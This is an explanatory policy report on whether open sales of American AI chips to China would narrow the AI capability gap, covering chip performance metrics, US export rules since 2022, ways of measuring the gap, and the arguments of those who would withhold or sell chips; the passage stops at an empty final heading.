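# How open sales of AI chips to China would affect the gap in AI capability between China and the United States

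## AI chips, export rules and ways to measure a gap

AI chips are the processors that companies use to train and run large AI models. American firms, Nvidia above all, design the best of them, and since October 2022 the United States has restricted their sale to China. The dispute over that policy is largely factual. If Chinese companies could buy as many current American chips as they wanted, their AI systems might catch up with American ones. The sales might instead take customers from China's own chip industry, keep Chinese developers dependent on American hardware and leave the American lead intact. Some people want to withhold the chips, some want to sell them, and some would sell them only up to a fixed share of what the United States has. People also disagree about how the size of the lead affects developers' behaviour, particularly whether they take less care over safety when a rival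 is close behind.

### What an AI chip does

A large AI model consists mostly of numbers, and running it means repeatedly multiplying and adding them. An AI chip does this quickly because it has thousands of small arithmetic units that work at the same time. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing power behind AI, describes two core parts of the chip. The logic die is the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it hold the model's numbers and feed them to the logic die. If the memory is too slow, the arithmetic units sit idle. The links between chips also matter, because training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips that must keep exchanging results as they work.

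Compute is the computing power available for AI, measured as the number of chips weighted by the performance of each. Developers use it for training, experiments and serving users. Training sets the model's numbers by running enormous amounts of text and other data through it. Experiments are trial runs, usually much smaller, that researchers use to choose designs and data for a full training run. Serving users also requires compute because the model does arithmetic for every answer. Epoch AI explains that this happens in two stages with different demands. Reading the user's prompt takes a lot of arithmetic, while writing the answer requires repeatedly fetching the model's numbers from memory, so memory speed limits how fast the model can respond.

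Most AI chips can do all of this work, though some do it better than others, and their owner can move them from one job to another. Knowing how many chips a country has bought is therefore not enough to determine how much of the compute went into building better models.

### Total processing performance

US export thresholds rest mainly on a measure of speed named total processing performance, or TPP. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, give the formula:

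TPP = 2 × M × b

Here M is the peak number of multiply-and-add steps the chip can do per second, in trillions, and b is the bit length of the numbers it works on. The factor of 2 is there because each step is two operations, a multiplication and an addition. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

Multiplying by the bit length stops a chip from looking faster just because it works on shorter, less precise numbers. The Ascend 950 from Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, does about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers and 2,000 trillion on 4-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 8,000 in both cases.

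| Chip | TPP | Compared with an H200 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 (slowed-down model for China) | about 2,400 | 0.15 |
| Huawei Ascend 950 | 8,000 | 0.5 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 12,500 | 0.8 |
| Nvidia H200 | about 16,000 | 1 |
| Nvidia B300 (Blackwell generation) | about 55,000 | 3.5 |

These are rounded values calculated from published specifications. The H200 value follows from The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which equates 12 million TPP with about 750 H100 or H200 chips. The B300 and H20 values follow from ratios calculated by Del Sozzo and colleagues. Epoch AI's specification for the B300 gives nearly the same value, 54,000.

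Huawei has two rows because its newer chip, the 950, is slower by this measure than the 910C. The 910C can do 780 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, well above the 950, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*. Many of the 910C's logic dies reportedly came from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that also makes Nvidia's chips. For the 950, Huawei depends much more on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC. Epoch AI thinks Huawei chose smaller dies for the 950 because large ones are too often defective when made with SMIC's less mature process. Huawei is producing both chips in 2026, but it builds the 910C from a stock of foreign parts that Epoch AI expects to run out this year.

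TPP doesn't account for memory bandwidth, the links between chips, or software. Nvidia's B300 has nearly seven times the arithmetic speed of the best version of Huawei's Ascend 950 but only twice its memory bandwidth, so the Huawei chip is less far behind at generating answers than at training models. Huawei also tightly links 384 chips in one system, while Nvidia's standard rack holds 72. But Epoch AI judges Huawei's software far less mature than Nvidia's, so Huawei's chips probably reach a smaller share of their theoretical speed.

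The measure is still useful for showing how a rule change affects the gap between individual chips. When the H20 was the best chip that Nvidia could sell to China, the best chip on sale in the United States had 23.6 times its TPP. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that permission to sell the H200 cut that ratio to 3.54 and gave foreign buyers about twice as much TPP per dollar. Their comparison stops at the B300, but Nvidia has since begun selling its next generation, Rubin, so the gap per chip has grown again.

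### The rules since October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces export controls. Its first rule on AI chips, in October 2022, restricted any chip that had both a TPP of at least 4,800 and links to other chips carrying at least 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's leading chips, the A100 and H100, met both conditions. Nvidia then made the A800 and H800, which were nearly the same chips with slower links. The slower links made the H800 legal to sell, even though its TPP was more than three times the threshold.

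BIS closed that route in October 2023. It replaced the link-speed test with a test of performance density (TPP divided by chip area) and extended the licence requirement to 43 countries to stop resale, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. Nvidia then designed the H20 to stay within the new limits.

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published the Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences worldwide and given many countries a fixed allocation of chips. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). The US government restricted sales of the H20 in April 2025, then in August announced a deal that let Nvidia and AMD sell to China in return for 15 per cent of the proceeds, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why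 is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025).

JD Supra (2026) reports that President Trump went further on 8 December 2025, saying that Nvidia could sell the H200, and AMD its comparable MI325X, for a 25 per cent fee. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. Officials would now judge each application for chips below 21,000 TPP on its merits, under conditions on volume and use, instead of presuming refusal.

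On 16 November 2026, BIS released a rule on remote access, the renting of chips in data centres abroad, which took effect three days later. The rule also formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) says that companies already renting out large amounts of computing power to Chinese customers have 90 days to obtain a licence.

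On 17 November Nvidia said it was no longer shipping licensed chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H200, to China. It gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

In the same week, Trump told Fox News that he would allow sales of Blackwell chips in "two years or three years", once newer chips had replaced them. Most of that period falls after his term ends in January 2029 (The Straits Times, *Trump suggests US can sell Blackwell chips to China in future*).

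Congress is moving towards tighter rules. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) describes three bills that their sponsors want to attach to the annual defence act. The Chip Security Act targets smuggling, the Match Act would press allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China, and the AI Overwatch Act deals with chip sales. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that on 3 December the last committee chairman whose consent the bills needed agreed to them. Congress had not yet passed the defence act.

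Accounts of the AI Overwatch Act differ on how long it would block advanced chips. Eastland writes that it would block chips of Blackwell calibre for at least 18 months, while *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a revised version that would permanently ban the most advanced chips.

### Open sales are a hypothetical

No American company today may sell its current AI chips to Chinese buyers without a licence, a cap or a special tariff, and neither the administration nor the leaders of Congress propose allowing such sales. Claims about what open sales would do are therefore forecasts, and even the closest real cases differ from open sales in some way. Some forecasts start from measured quantities, such as how many chips Nvidia makes, while others depend on a model of how buyers, factories and governments would respond.

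Before October 2022, trade was open and Chinese companies could order the same A100 chips as anyone else. Those sales are a poor guide to how many chips China would buy today, because demand before ChatGPT was a small fraction of what it is now. The period from late 2022 to October 2023 is arguably a better guide. Chinese firms could then buy the H800, a nearly current chip with one weakness, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek reportedly used a few thousand of them for the models that made it well known. However, H800 sales ended before the largest build-up of data centres began.

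The H20 and H200 licences are recent, but the chips were old or slow and the volumes were small. In December 2025, four months after the H20 deal, Senator Mike Rounds met Nvidia's chief executive and said afterwards that the company was selling no chips in China. H200 deliveries lagged far behind approvals. By 11 May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to records that Lau and colleagues cite, but none had shipped. Some shipped later. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper sales to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October, but about 600,000 H200s were still in Hong Kong because Beijing had not yet let them in, according to Financial Express (2026), citing Reuters. These episodes show something about how the two governments behave, but they give little evidence of what Chinese developers would do with an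 unlimited supply of the best chips.

### Ratio, difference and lag

People who say the gap is closing and people who say it is growing can both be right, because they may be measuring different things. Suppose the United States has compute equal to 10 million H100 chips and China has 2 million, and a year later the totals are 30 million and 10 million. The United States then has three times as much compute as China instead of five times, but the difference has grown from 8 million chips to 20 million.

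The gap in compute can narrow, widen or stay the same, depending on how it is measured. In an example where American compute grows from 10 million to 30 million units in a year and Chinese compute grows from 2 million to 10 million, the ratio between them falls from 5 to 3, but the absolute difference rises from 8 million to 20 million. If the United States had 2 million units a year before the first date, China is exactly twelve months behind at both dates, so the gap measured in time is unchanged.

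The leader's growth rate links the ratio and the lag. If American compute multiplies by g each year and China trails by L years, the ratio is g to the power L. In the example L is one year, so the ratio equals the leader's growth over the past year, and it fell because that growth slowed from fivefold to threefold. Solving for the lag gives L = ln(ratio) / ln(g), so the same ratio means a shorter lag when the leader grows faster. A ratio of 10, for example, means a lag of about 25 months if the leader's compute triples every year, but about 17 months if it grows fivefold.

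If the concern is how many AI agents each side can run or how many users it can serve at once, the ratio and the difference are the natural measures of the gap. The argument about safety depends more on lag, since a developer who wants to delay a release for more testing needs to know how long a rival would take to catch up. The relevant lag is in capability, meaning the number of months before the best Chinese model can do what the best American model could already do. It can differ from the lag in compute because a follower can copy methods that the leader had to discover, and can use its chips well or badly.

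### Stock and flow

Compute can mean all the chips a country has installed (its stock) or the chips it adds in one year (its flow). Published ratios mix the two. In the example above, assuming neither country retired any chips, the United States added 20 million chips' worth during the year and China added 8 million. The ratio of US to Chinese compute is therefore 2.5 when measured by flow and 3 when measured by stock at the end of the year.

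Export policy changes the flow of chips, meaning the number bought each year. If China had bought another 2 million chips that year without reducing American purchases, the ratio of American to Chinese flow would have fallen to 2 and the ratio of stocks to 2.5. A change in flow affects the stock of AI chips much sooner than it would in a slow industry, where it takes many years, because two thirds of the American stock at the end of that year was less than a year old.

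The size of the gap depends on what is measured. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia will ship chips equivalent to 23 million H100s, about 25 times the 880,000 H100 equivalents that Huawei will produce. The ratio by number of chips is only about four to one, which is misleading because it ignores differences in performance. The 25-to-one ratio covers one year's output from two manufacturers, not all the compute in each country. Nvidia sells worldwide, other companies in both countries make AI chips, and Chinese firms still hold Nvidia chips from earlier years. The ratio of American to Chinese compute could therefore be far below 25 even if Epoch AI's estimate is correct. The figure of 3.54 from Del Sozzo and colleagues compares one chip with another, so it would stay the same however many H200s China bought.

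A count of AI chips by country depends on whether chips are assigned by location, owner or user. For example, a Chinese developer might rent a chip by the hour in a Malaysian data centre whose owner is neither Chinese nor American. That chip is part of China's total if chips are assigned by user, but not if they are assigned by location.

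## The case for withholding chips

People who want to keep AI chips from China argue from six premises:

1. Compute is a main input to AI capability.
2. China is short of compute and cannot soon make enough chips of its own.
3. American chips sold to China would therefore add to its total.
4. Many older chips can do the work of fewer new ones, so selling only older chips does not solve the problem.
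5. An advantage in compute grows over time through revenue, experiments and AI's help with research.
6. A larger American lead makes the United States and its allies more secure and leaves time to make AI safe.

The argument depends on nearly all of these being true. For instance, if China could soon make enough chips itself, a ban would cost Nvidia revenue without slowing Chinese developers for long.

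### "As large of a lead as possible"

Before 2022, US controls had a more modest aim. According to CNAS's *The Illusion of Controls* (2023), the government refused exports likely to serve a military purpose, or that would end the US advantage in commercial technologies with possible military uses. Officials thought it was enough to stay a couple of generations ahead. They called this a "sliding scale" because a chip could become acceptable to sell once newer chips had overtaken it.

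Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, dropped that approach in a September 2022 speech, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*. He said advanced logic and memory chips were so basic to other technologies that the United States "must maintain as large of a lead as possible". He also said sanctions had forced Russia to put chips from dishwashers into military equipment, and concluded that export controls could harm an adversary as well as prevent the spread of a technology. Kevin Wolf, an export-control lawyer, called the speech "a transformational document" in ChinaTalk's *New Chip Export Controls Explained*. The first controls on AI chips followed less than a month later.

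Under the sliding scale, an official could approve a chip because it was two generations old, but the new doctrine of keeping the lead "as large as possible" rules out any sale that would shrink it. The Biden administration never went that far, and it left the H20 on sale. *Sullivan reiterates de-risking instead of decoupling Chinese trade* (Medill on the Hill, 2024) reports that in October 2024 Sullivan said it would be a mistake to return to the Cold War, when rivals hardly traded. He wanted controls only on technology that could give another country a military advantage.

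Others kept using the phrase after Biden left office. Tarun Chhabra, who had explained the strategy for the administration at Brookings (2022) two weeks after the speech, later became head of national security at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In his Senate testimony of 2 December 2025, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, he again asked for "as large of a lead as possible". Six days later Trump announced the H200 sales. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia's H200 Chips to China*, Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the US think tank, wrote that the decision "effectively ends this policy".

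### Why compute matters

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts more weight on compute than most. His company competes with Chinese developers and would gain from the policy he recommends, so his reasoning needs checking. His *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* starts from scaling laws, the regular improvement in a model's results as developers put more compute into training it. In his invented example, a model that costs $1 million to train solves 20 per cent of important coding tasks, a $10 million model solves 40 per cent and a $100 million model solves 60 per cent.

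Amodei wrote the essay in January 2025, when DeepSeek's cheap models had persuaded many people that clever methods could make up for a lack of chips. He replied that when training gets cheaper, developers spend the same amount or more to train a better model. If both countries adopt a new method that doubles what every chip can achieve, the ratio between what their chips can achieve stays the same.

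This holds only if capability keeps rising with compute and China doesn't gain more from new methods than the United States does. China may well gain more, because a follower can copy. The Atlantic Council's *Why exporting advanced chips to China endangers US AI leadership* puts the American share of the world's AI computing power at 74 per cent in mid-2025 and the Chinese share at 14 per cent, a ratio of 5.3. If American compute triples every year, that ratio means a compute lag of about 18 months. But Anthropic's *2028* (2026) says only that American models are at least several months ahead. Anthropic says China has stayed close because of its talented researchers, its smuggled and rented chips, and distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one). This explanation is plausible, but it implies that a lead in compute doesn't produce an equal lead in capability.

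### China's shortage

McGuire's main argument is that China is short of chips. He thinks China equals or surpasses the United States in data, talent, algorithms, applications and electricity, and he concludes that chip controls are the only American policy that can slow it down. Chhabra similarly calls access to chips and chipmaking tools the "most significant, controllable factor" in whether China catches up.

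Chinese executives have said their companies are short of chips. CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, as saying in July 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In May 2025 Wang Qi, a vice-president of Tencent's cloud business, called the shortage of chips and computing resources the most severe problem. These statements carry some weight because they give Washington a reason to keep the controls, which Chinese companies would rather see lifted.

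Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* says that a lack of capital, as well as export controls, restricts the compute of Chinese developers, especially start-ups. A start-up that can't afford chips would gain little from open sales, while Alibaba, which plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, would gain much more.

The case also depends on the shortage lasting until transformative AI arrives. In January 2025 Amodei thought AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. In an essay of May 2026, Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028. On that timetable the shortage only has to last a few more years, and it probably will, since Huawei is making about 4 per cent as much compute as Nvidia this year. If such AI is decades away, China has time to build the chip industry it lacks.

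### What each sale would add

If China is short of chips, an imported chip adds to its compute unless it replaces one that China would have made, smuggled or rented. Tim Fist, director of emerging technology at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, warned that the H200 would outperform anything China could make until 2028 (quoted in Carroll, 2025, *Trump's Nvidia move could help China win the AI war, analysts say*). McGuire estimates that three million H200s in one year would at least triple the compute China could add at home.

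American chips could, however, take orders away from Huawei. Chhabra expects Beijing to prevent this by buying foreign chips only until Chinese ones can replace them. He says China did the same with 5G telecoms equipment, using foreign suppliers to fill gaps in its supply chain until its own companies could compete abroad. Anthropic adds that China could use American chips at home and send its own chips to data centres in other countries. China would then control more chips in total even if Nvidia took over the Chinese market.

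Neither reply works if Huawei loses so many orders that it makes far fewer chips. Sales also add nothing to China's chip supply when Beijing keeps the chips out, as it did with many of the licensed H200s.

### Older chips in large numbers

The Trump administration's compromise was to sell the H200 and hold back the newer Blackwell chips. McGuire objects that a company can connect large numbers of slower chips into a data centre that can train the most advanced models. Chinese companies already do this with their own chips, according to the Atlantic Council, which expects them to build H200 clusters that rival Blackwell ones at a higher price.

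By TPP, about 3.5 H200s match one B300. The Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026) reports that Nvidia and AMD had applied to sell more than 3.4 million H200s and comparable AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties. If all of them were H200s, they would have the combined arithmetic speed of nearly a million B300s. The roughly 880,000 that the Commerce Department approved would match about 250,000 B300s.

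The conversion assumes that older chips work together as well as new ones, and that their owner can power more of them. A shortage of power is unlikely to stop China, which by Chhabra's figures added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times as much as the United States. It is harder to judge from TPP how well the chips would work together. Older chips should do well at running experiments and serving users, because that work can be split among many separate groups of chips. A single large training run is more demanding, because using more, slower chips requires more communication between them. But even if some speed is lost, limiting only the speed of each chip doesn't limit China's total compute, so the government has to limit the number of chips as well.

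### How an advantage might grow

Anthropic expects a lead in compute to be self-reinforcing. A developer with more chips can serve more customers and use the revenue to buy more chips. It can also run more experiments and so find better methods. As AI models do more of the research, the developer with the best models also gets the most help in building the next ones.

Amodei said in January 2025 that if China obtained millions of chips, both it and the United States would have extremely powerful AI. He feared that China would then pull ahead by putting more of its talent and money into military uses. If China couldn't obtain the chips, he said, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a time. He said they might make that lead last, but that this was unclear.

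The American lead will grow only if American developers gain more from each round of improvement than Chinese developers gain by copying it. Distillation makes this harder, because each better American model also gives Chinese developers better training data. Anthropic therefore wants action against distillation as well as tighter chip controls, and thinks the two together could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. If copying stays easy, withholding chips might only keep the gap steady, not widen it.

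### Commercial chips and the armed forces

Supporters of a ban say chips sold to Chinese companies will help the Chinese military. Some of the help would be direct. Michael Horowitz, who writes for the Council on Foreign Relations, points to research showing that the military is trying to obtain Nvidia chips. It also buys models from commercial developers. Anthropic says the military has deployed DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and to support offensive cyber operations.

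China's policy of military-civil fusion steers commercial technology towards the armed forces, so the Atlantic Council doubts that selling only to approved companies would prevent military use. The Commerce Department approved the sale of 272,000 chips, about 31 per cent of the total, to Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD. The Pentagon has identified all four as having ties to the Chinese military, according to the Associated Press. These approvals are weak evidence that the military would have used the chips, because all four companies have very large civilian businesses and approval does not mean the chips were delivered. BIS also says that applicants had to meet extra national security requirements.

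Export controls can do little to stop China's armed forces from buying a small number of chips. Amodei doesn't think the controls were ever meant to keep out a few tens of thousands of chips. He argues that smugglers can hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion. The military argument for withholding chips is therefore strongest when it is about China's overall AI capability, which depends on millions of chips.

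In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argues that a country with 100 million AI "geniuses" could assign 10 million each to strategy, making drones and weapons research. He compares a country three years behind to medieval swordsmen facing marines of the Second World War. The comparison depends on AI becoming as powerful as he expects and on armed forces adopting it quickly. Anthropic says that China could field a new capability within weeks, but gives no example of an army doing so. Horowitz has the more immediate concern that chips sold now would arrive in time to matter for an invasion of Taiwan, which many American military leaders believe Xi Jinping wants to be able to launch by 2027.

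### How much to withhold

Amodei wants the strictest ban. In January 2025 he wanted to stop sales of the H20, which were then legal, and a year later he wrote that "we should absolutely not be selling chips" to the Chinese Communist Party, as Quartz reports. But he also says the aim is to prevent military dominance, and that people in China should share in AI's benefits for science and medicine. A chip ban can't block military uses while allowing scientific and medical ones, because the same chips serve both.

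Members of Congress have proposed narrower or temporary bans. Republican senator Pete Ricketts and a bipartisan group introduced the SAFE Chips Act in 2025, which would stop sales of the H200 and Blackwell for 30 months. Republican senator Jim Banks first proposed the Gain AI Act, which would have allowed sales to China after American customers had first choice. His current bill, the AI Overwatch Act, is stricter. Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren supports the AI Overwatch Act, the Match Act and the Chip Security Act, Eastland reports.

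Both parties supported restricting chip sales before this autumn. The House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for the AI Overwatch Act in January (Kasanmascheff, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, 2026). As introduced, the bill would require the Commerce Department to notify Congress at least 30 days before approving certain licences, so that Congress could block them. Calls for new limits grew in November after Nvidia's chief executive stepped down over his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a partner company that the government suspects of helping China obtain restricted chips (The Korea Times, *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction*, 2026). The scandal is relevant to smuggling and to trust in Nvidia, but it is weak evidence about how much compute adds to capability or whether a lead compounds.

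### Winning or buying time

Ricketts and McGuire both describe a race that the United States should win. Chhabra wants American developers to "remain dominant". In its essay, Anthropic objects to the word "race" because the word suggests a finish line, but the company also wants a commanding lead, partly to stop authoritarian governments from using AI to automate surveillance and repression.

Anthropic also values the lead because it allows time for safety work. It argues that when a rival is close behind, companies feel pressure to skip tests before release and governments hesitate to regulate. Whether a longer lead makes developers more careful is a separate question. Anthropic adds that Chinese developers currently take less care, citing a count that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025.

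If a developer is 12 months ahead and spends three months on extra testing while its rival keeps working, its lead shrinks to nine months. Someone who wants the lead in order to win has reason to oppose that delay, while someone who wants it for safety would see time for testing as the purpose of the lead. They may also disagree about when to stop tightening the controls, because a longer lead is always better for winning, but a lead that already covers the time needed for testing may be long enough for safety.

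## The case for selling chips

Most people who want to sell chips to China also want the United States to stay ahead. Jensen Huang, who then led Nvidia, told Dwarkesh Patel in an April 2026 interview that America should always have the best technology, the most of it and the first access to it. He disagrees with Amodei about what the country should be ahead in. Huang describes AI as a five-layer cake, with energy at the bottom and chips, models and applications among the layers above it. He sees no reason for chip companies to lose a whole market so that model companies can benefit.

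Huang's allies include Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler, and David Sacks, who served as Trump's AI czar. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, has made the fullest written case. Between them, they argue that sales take business from Huawei, keep Chinese developers on American software, and pay for American research, and that withholding chips only makes China build its own sooner.

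Nvidia profits from every sale, and Huang owned about 3.61 per cent of the $4 trillion company when he resigned on 12 November 2026, according to Onmanorama's *Nvidia CEO and co-founder Jensen Huang steps down* (2026). The US government collects 25 per cent on licensed H200s. BIS has an interest in having controls to enforce, and Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, asked Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million. ITIF says its goal is to make American chipmakers the most successful in the world. Anthropic and other American AI developers would gain from a ban. Albergotti (2025), in *The biggest fear in the AI race*, reports that executives at leading labs expected H200 sales to bring new competition from companies such as Alibaba.

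### Taking business from Huawei

China is the world's second-largest market for chips. Sacks told the radio host Hugh Hewitt in *David Sacks, President Trump's Czar On AI* (2025) that if Huawei has that market to itself, it will use the income to expand and then export cheap chips worldwide. If Alibaba buys an H200 instead of a Huawei chip, Huawei loses some of that income. White House adviser Sriram Krishnan made the same argument in Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025).

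Open sales would leave Huawei with less engineering experience as well as less money. Huawei competes with Nvidia by linking very large numbers of weaker chips. ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* describes a Huawei system that joins 8,192 chips and a plan to build clusters of more than 500,000. Engineers find many of the faults in systems that size only when demanding customers use them, so Huawei would learn more slowly if those customers bought from Nvidia.

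To win these orders, Nvidia needs to offer a better chip than Huawei's, but not its newest one. Lutnick said in July 2025 that he wanted to stay "one step ahead of what they can build", as Quartz reports. Nvidia would therefore have to offer a better chip whenever Huawei's improved. Lutnick was defending the H20, which has only about a fifth of the TPP of Huawei's 910C, so Nvidia had to sell it on other strengths, such as its software. The H200, by contrast, has about 1.3 times the TPP of the 910C.

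Nvidia would also have to sell a lot of chips. Small sales may be safe, but they can't do much to slow Huawei. The White House considered flooding the Chinese market to "overwhelm" Huawei but settled on licensed H200 sales, according to Tom's Hardware's *White House U-turn on Nvidia H200 AI accelerator exports*. Officials then told Albergotti that too few H200s would reach China for its companies to threaten American cloud providers abroad. In July 2026 Kessler told Congress that there had been "very few shipments", as FDD's *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026) reports.

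The blogger TheZvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, complains that Huang contradicts himself by claiming that Nvidia's sales would make no difference to how much compute China has, but would decide whether China stays with Nvidia's software. Patel raised a similar objection, and Huang replied that buyers who can't get the better chip take the only one available.

Both claims can be true if Huawei can replace nearly every chip that Nvidia doesn't sell. American sales would then add little to China's compute but take a lot of business from Huawei. If Huawei can't make that many chips, it still sells everything it makes, and the American chips add to China's total compute. The White House reportedly relied on an estimate that Huawei could make a few million 910Cs in 2026. But Kessler had told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips in 2025, according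 to Zafar's *China's Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most*.

### CUDA and the cost of leaving it

CUDA is the software platform that programmers use to run calculations on Nvidia chips. It includes programming tools and large libraries of ready-made routines for tasks such as multiplying big tables of numbers. Most AI researchers write in a framework such as PyTorch, which calls the CUDA routines for them, and never write CUDA code themselves. Huawei's equivalent of CUDA is CANN, which ITIF says is built to work with Huawei's own framework, MindSpore.

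A developer that moves from Nvidia to Huawei has to find substitutes for any routines that CANN lacks and rewrite code tuned for Nvidia chips. It must then check that the model still gives the same results and retune everything for the new chip's memory and links. ITIF warns that this can cause costly delays, and that developers who have switched once may not want to switch back.

Huang says buyers can't switch computing platforms from one day to the next, as they can with car brands. He compares CUDA to x86 and Arm, two processor designs that have stayed in wide use for decades because so much software depends on them. He also says that half the world's AI developers are in China and that China contributes more open models than any other country. If those developers tune their models for Huawei's chips, customers in India, the Middle East and Africa will get the best results from them. Huang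 says it would be "a horrible outcome" for the United States if DeepSeek released a model on Huawei's chips first.

Lutnick wanted to sell China enough chips for its developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack", according to Rabello's *Lutnick* (2025). Albergotti describes a plan to do this with a series of licences that would keep approved Chinese buyers about 18 months behind the best chips. Older chips run CUDA as well as new ones do, so Lutnick's argument supports selling them, provided Chinese developers still prefer them to Huawei's.

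### What leverage the dependence would give

One argument for selling chips to China in peacetime is that China would then rely on a supply the United States could cut off in a crisis. ITIF's *Stronger Semiconductor Export Controls on China Will Likely Harm Allied Semiconductor Competitiveness* (2023) argues that by pushing China to become self-sufficient, the United States gave up leverage it might need in response to Chinese armed aggression.

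If the United States cut off sales, the chips already in China would keep working. Just Security's *Selling AI Chips Won't Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology* compares an AI chip to a generator, because the manufacturer no longer controls what it powers once a customer owns it, whereas a power company can turn off the supply. The comparison is fair, but it somewhat understates the leverage that sales would give the United States. AI companies expand so fast that most of their chips are new, so a company that lost its supplier would fall behind within a year or two. That would be too slow to affect a short war, but a government planning for a long conflict would have to take it into account.

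A threat to cut off supplies also works only if the buyer expects them to continue otherwise. Chinese companies have little reason to expect that, because the United States has tightened its rules several times since 2022 and Congress may soon do so again. Just Security says the controls have already damaged Chinese companies' trust in American suppliers. The leverage also grows with the number of chips China buys, but China would already have had years of use from those chips by the time a crisis came.

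Nvidia's software may not tie developers to its chips as firmly as Huang suggests, either. Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's and Google's chips as well as Nvidia's, and Google trains its Gemini models on its own. Huang answered that switching takes a lot of work. That is a good argument about a small company in a country with few AI engineers, but it is less convincing about the handful of Chinese companies that train leading models, which can afford the engineers and matter most to the capability gap. DeepSeek trains on American chips but, according to Just Security, is adapting its software to run its finished models on Chinese ones. Huawei is also investing in ways to make CUDA work on chips other than Nvidia's.

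Beijing can limit the dependence by deciding what Chinese companies may buy. Some Chinese leaders found Lutnick's remark about addiction "insulting", according to a Financial Times report cited in OODA Loop's *China Tells Tech Giants to Halt Nvidia H20 Orders*, and China stepped up its efforts to move away from foreign chips. When Trump approved H200 exports, Chinese regulators asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent how many they wanted. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* says the regulators considered allowing imports only for companies that also bought Chinese chips. Financial Express, citing Reuters, reports that several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each by November 2026.

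FDD, a Washington think tank that opposes the sales, shares Chhabra's view that American chips are only a stopgap for Beijing. The Chinese government can let in more of them when its companies are struggling and fewer when Huawei has chips to sell. If that is right, the sales give China's chip industry more time to develop.

Sacks conceded much of this in December 2025. He told Hewitt that the Chinese government "sees the same thing we do" and would probably keep the H200s out to help Huawei. Administration officials took Beijing's reluctance as a sign that they were right about dependence. The reluctance is some evidence that Beijing shares their view, but it also makes the policy harder to carry out, because Beijing has more reason to refuse American chips the more they would slow Huawei.

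### Paying for American research

Chip companies pay for research out of their sales. ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025) models what would happen if the United States stopped selling semiconductors of every kind to China at once. It estimates that American companies would lose about $77 billion in sales in the first year, and that the industry's research spending would fall by $14 billion, or 24 per cent.

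The estimate covers far more than AI chips, and applying it to Nvidia would be a mistake. Nvidia's licensed sales to China were about 2 per cent of its revenue in the quarter that ended in October 2026, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*, and its profit that quarter was $65.3 billion. Open sales would bring in much more than licensed ones did, but a company this profitable can already afford the research it wants to do. The argument is stronger for less profitable chip companies.

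ITIF's model also fits badly with the argument that Huawei would gain the business Nvidia loses. Of the $77 billion that American companies would lose, mainland Chinese companies would gain only $9 billion, and South Korean, European, Taiwanese and Japanese companies would take most of the rest. AI chips may be different, since China has few foreign alternatives to Nvidia and AMD.

If the aim is revenue, the United States should sell its newest and most expensive chips and charge no fee. ITIF opposes the 25 per cent fee because it wants chipmakers to spend that money on research. However, a sale to China raises revenue only if Nvidia couldn't have sold the same chip to someone else.

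### Pushing China towards self-sufficiency

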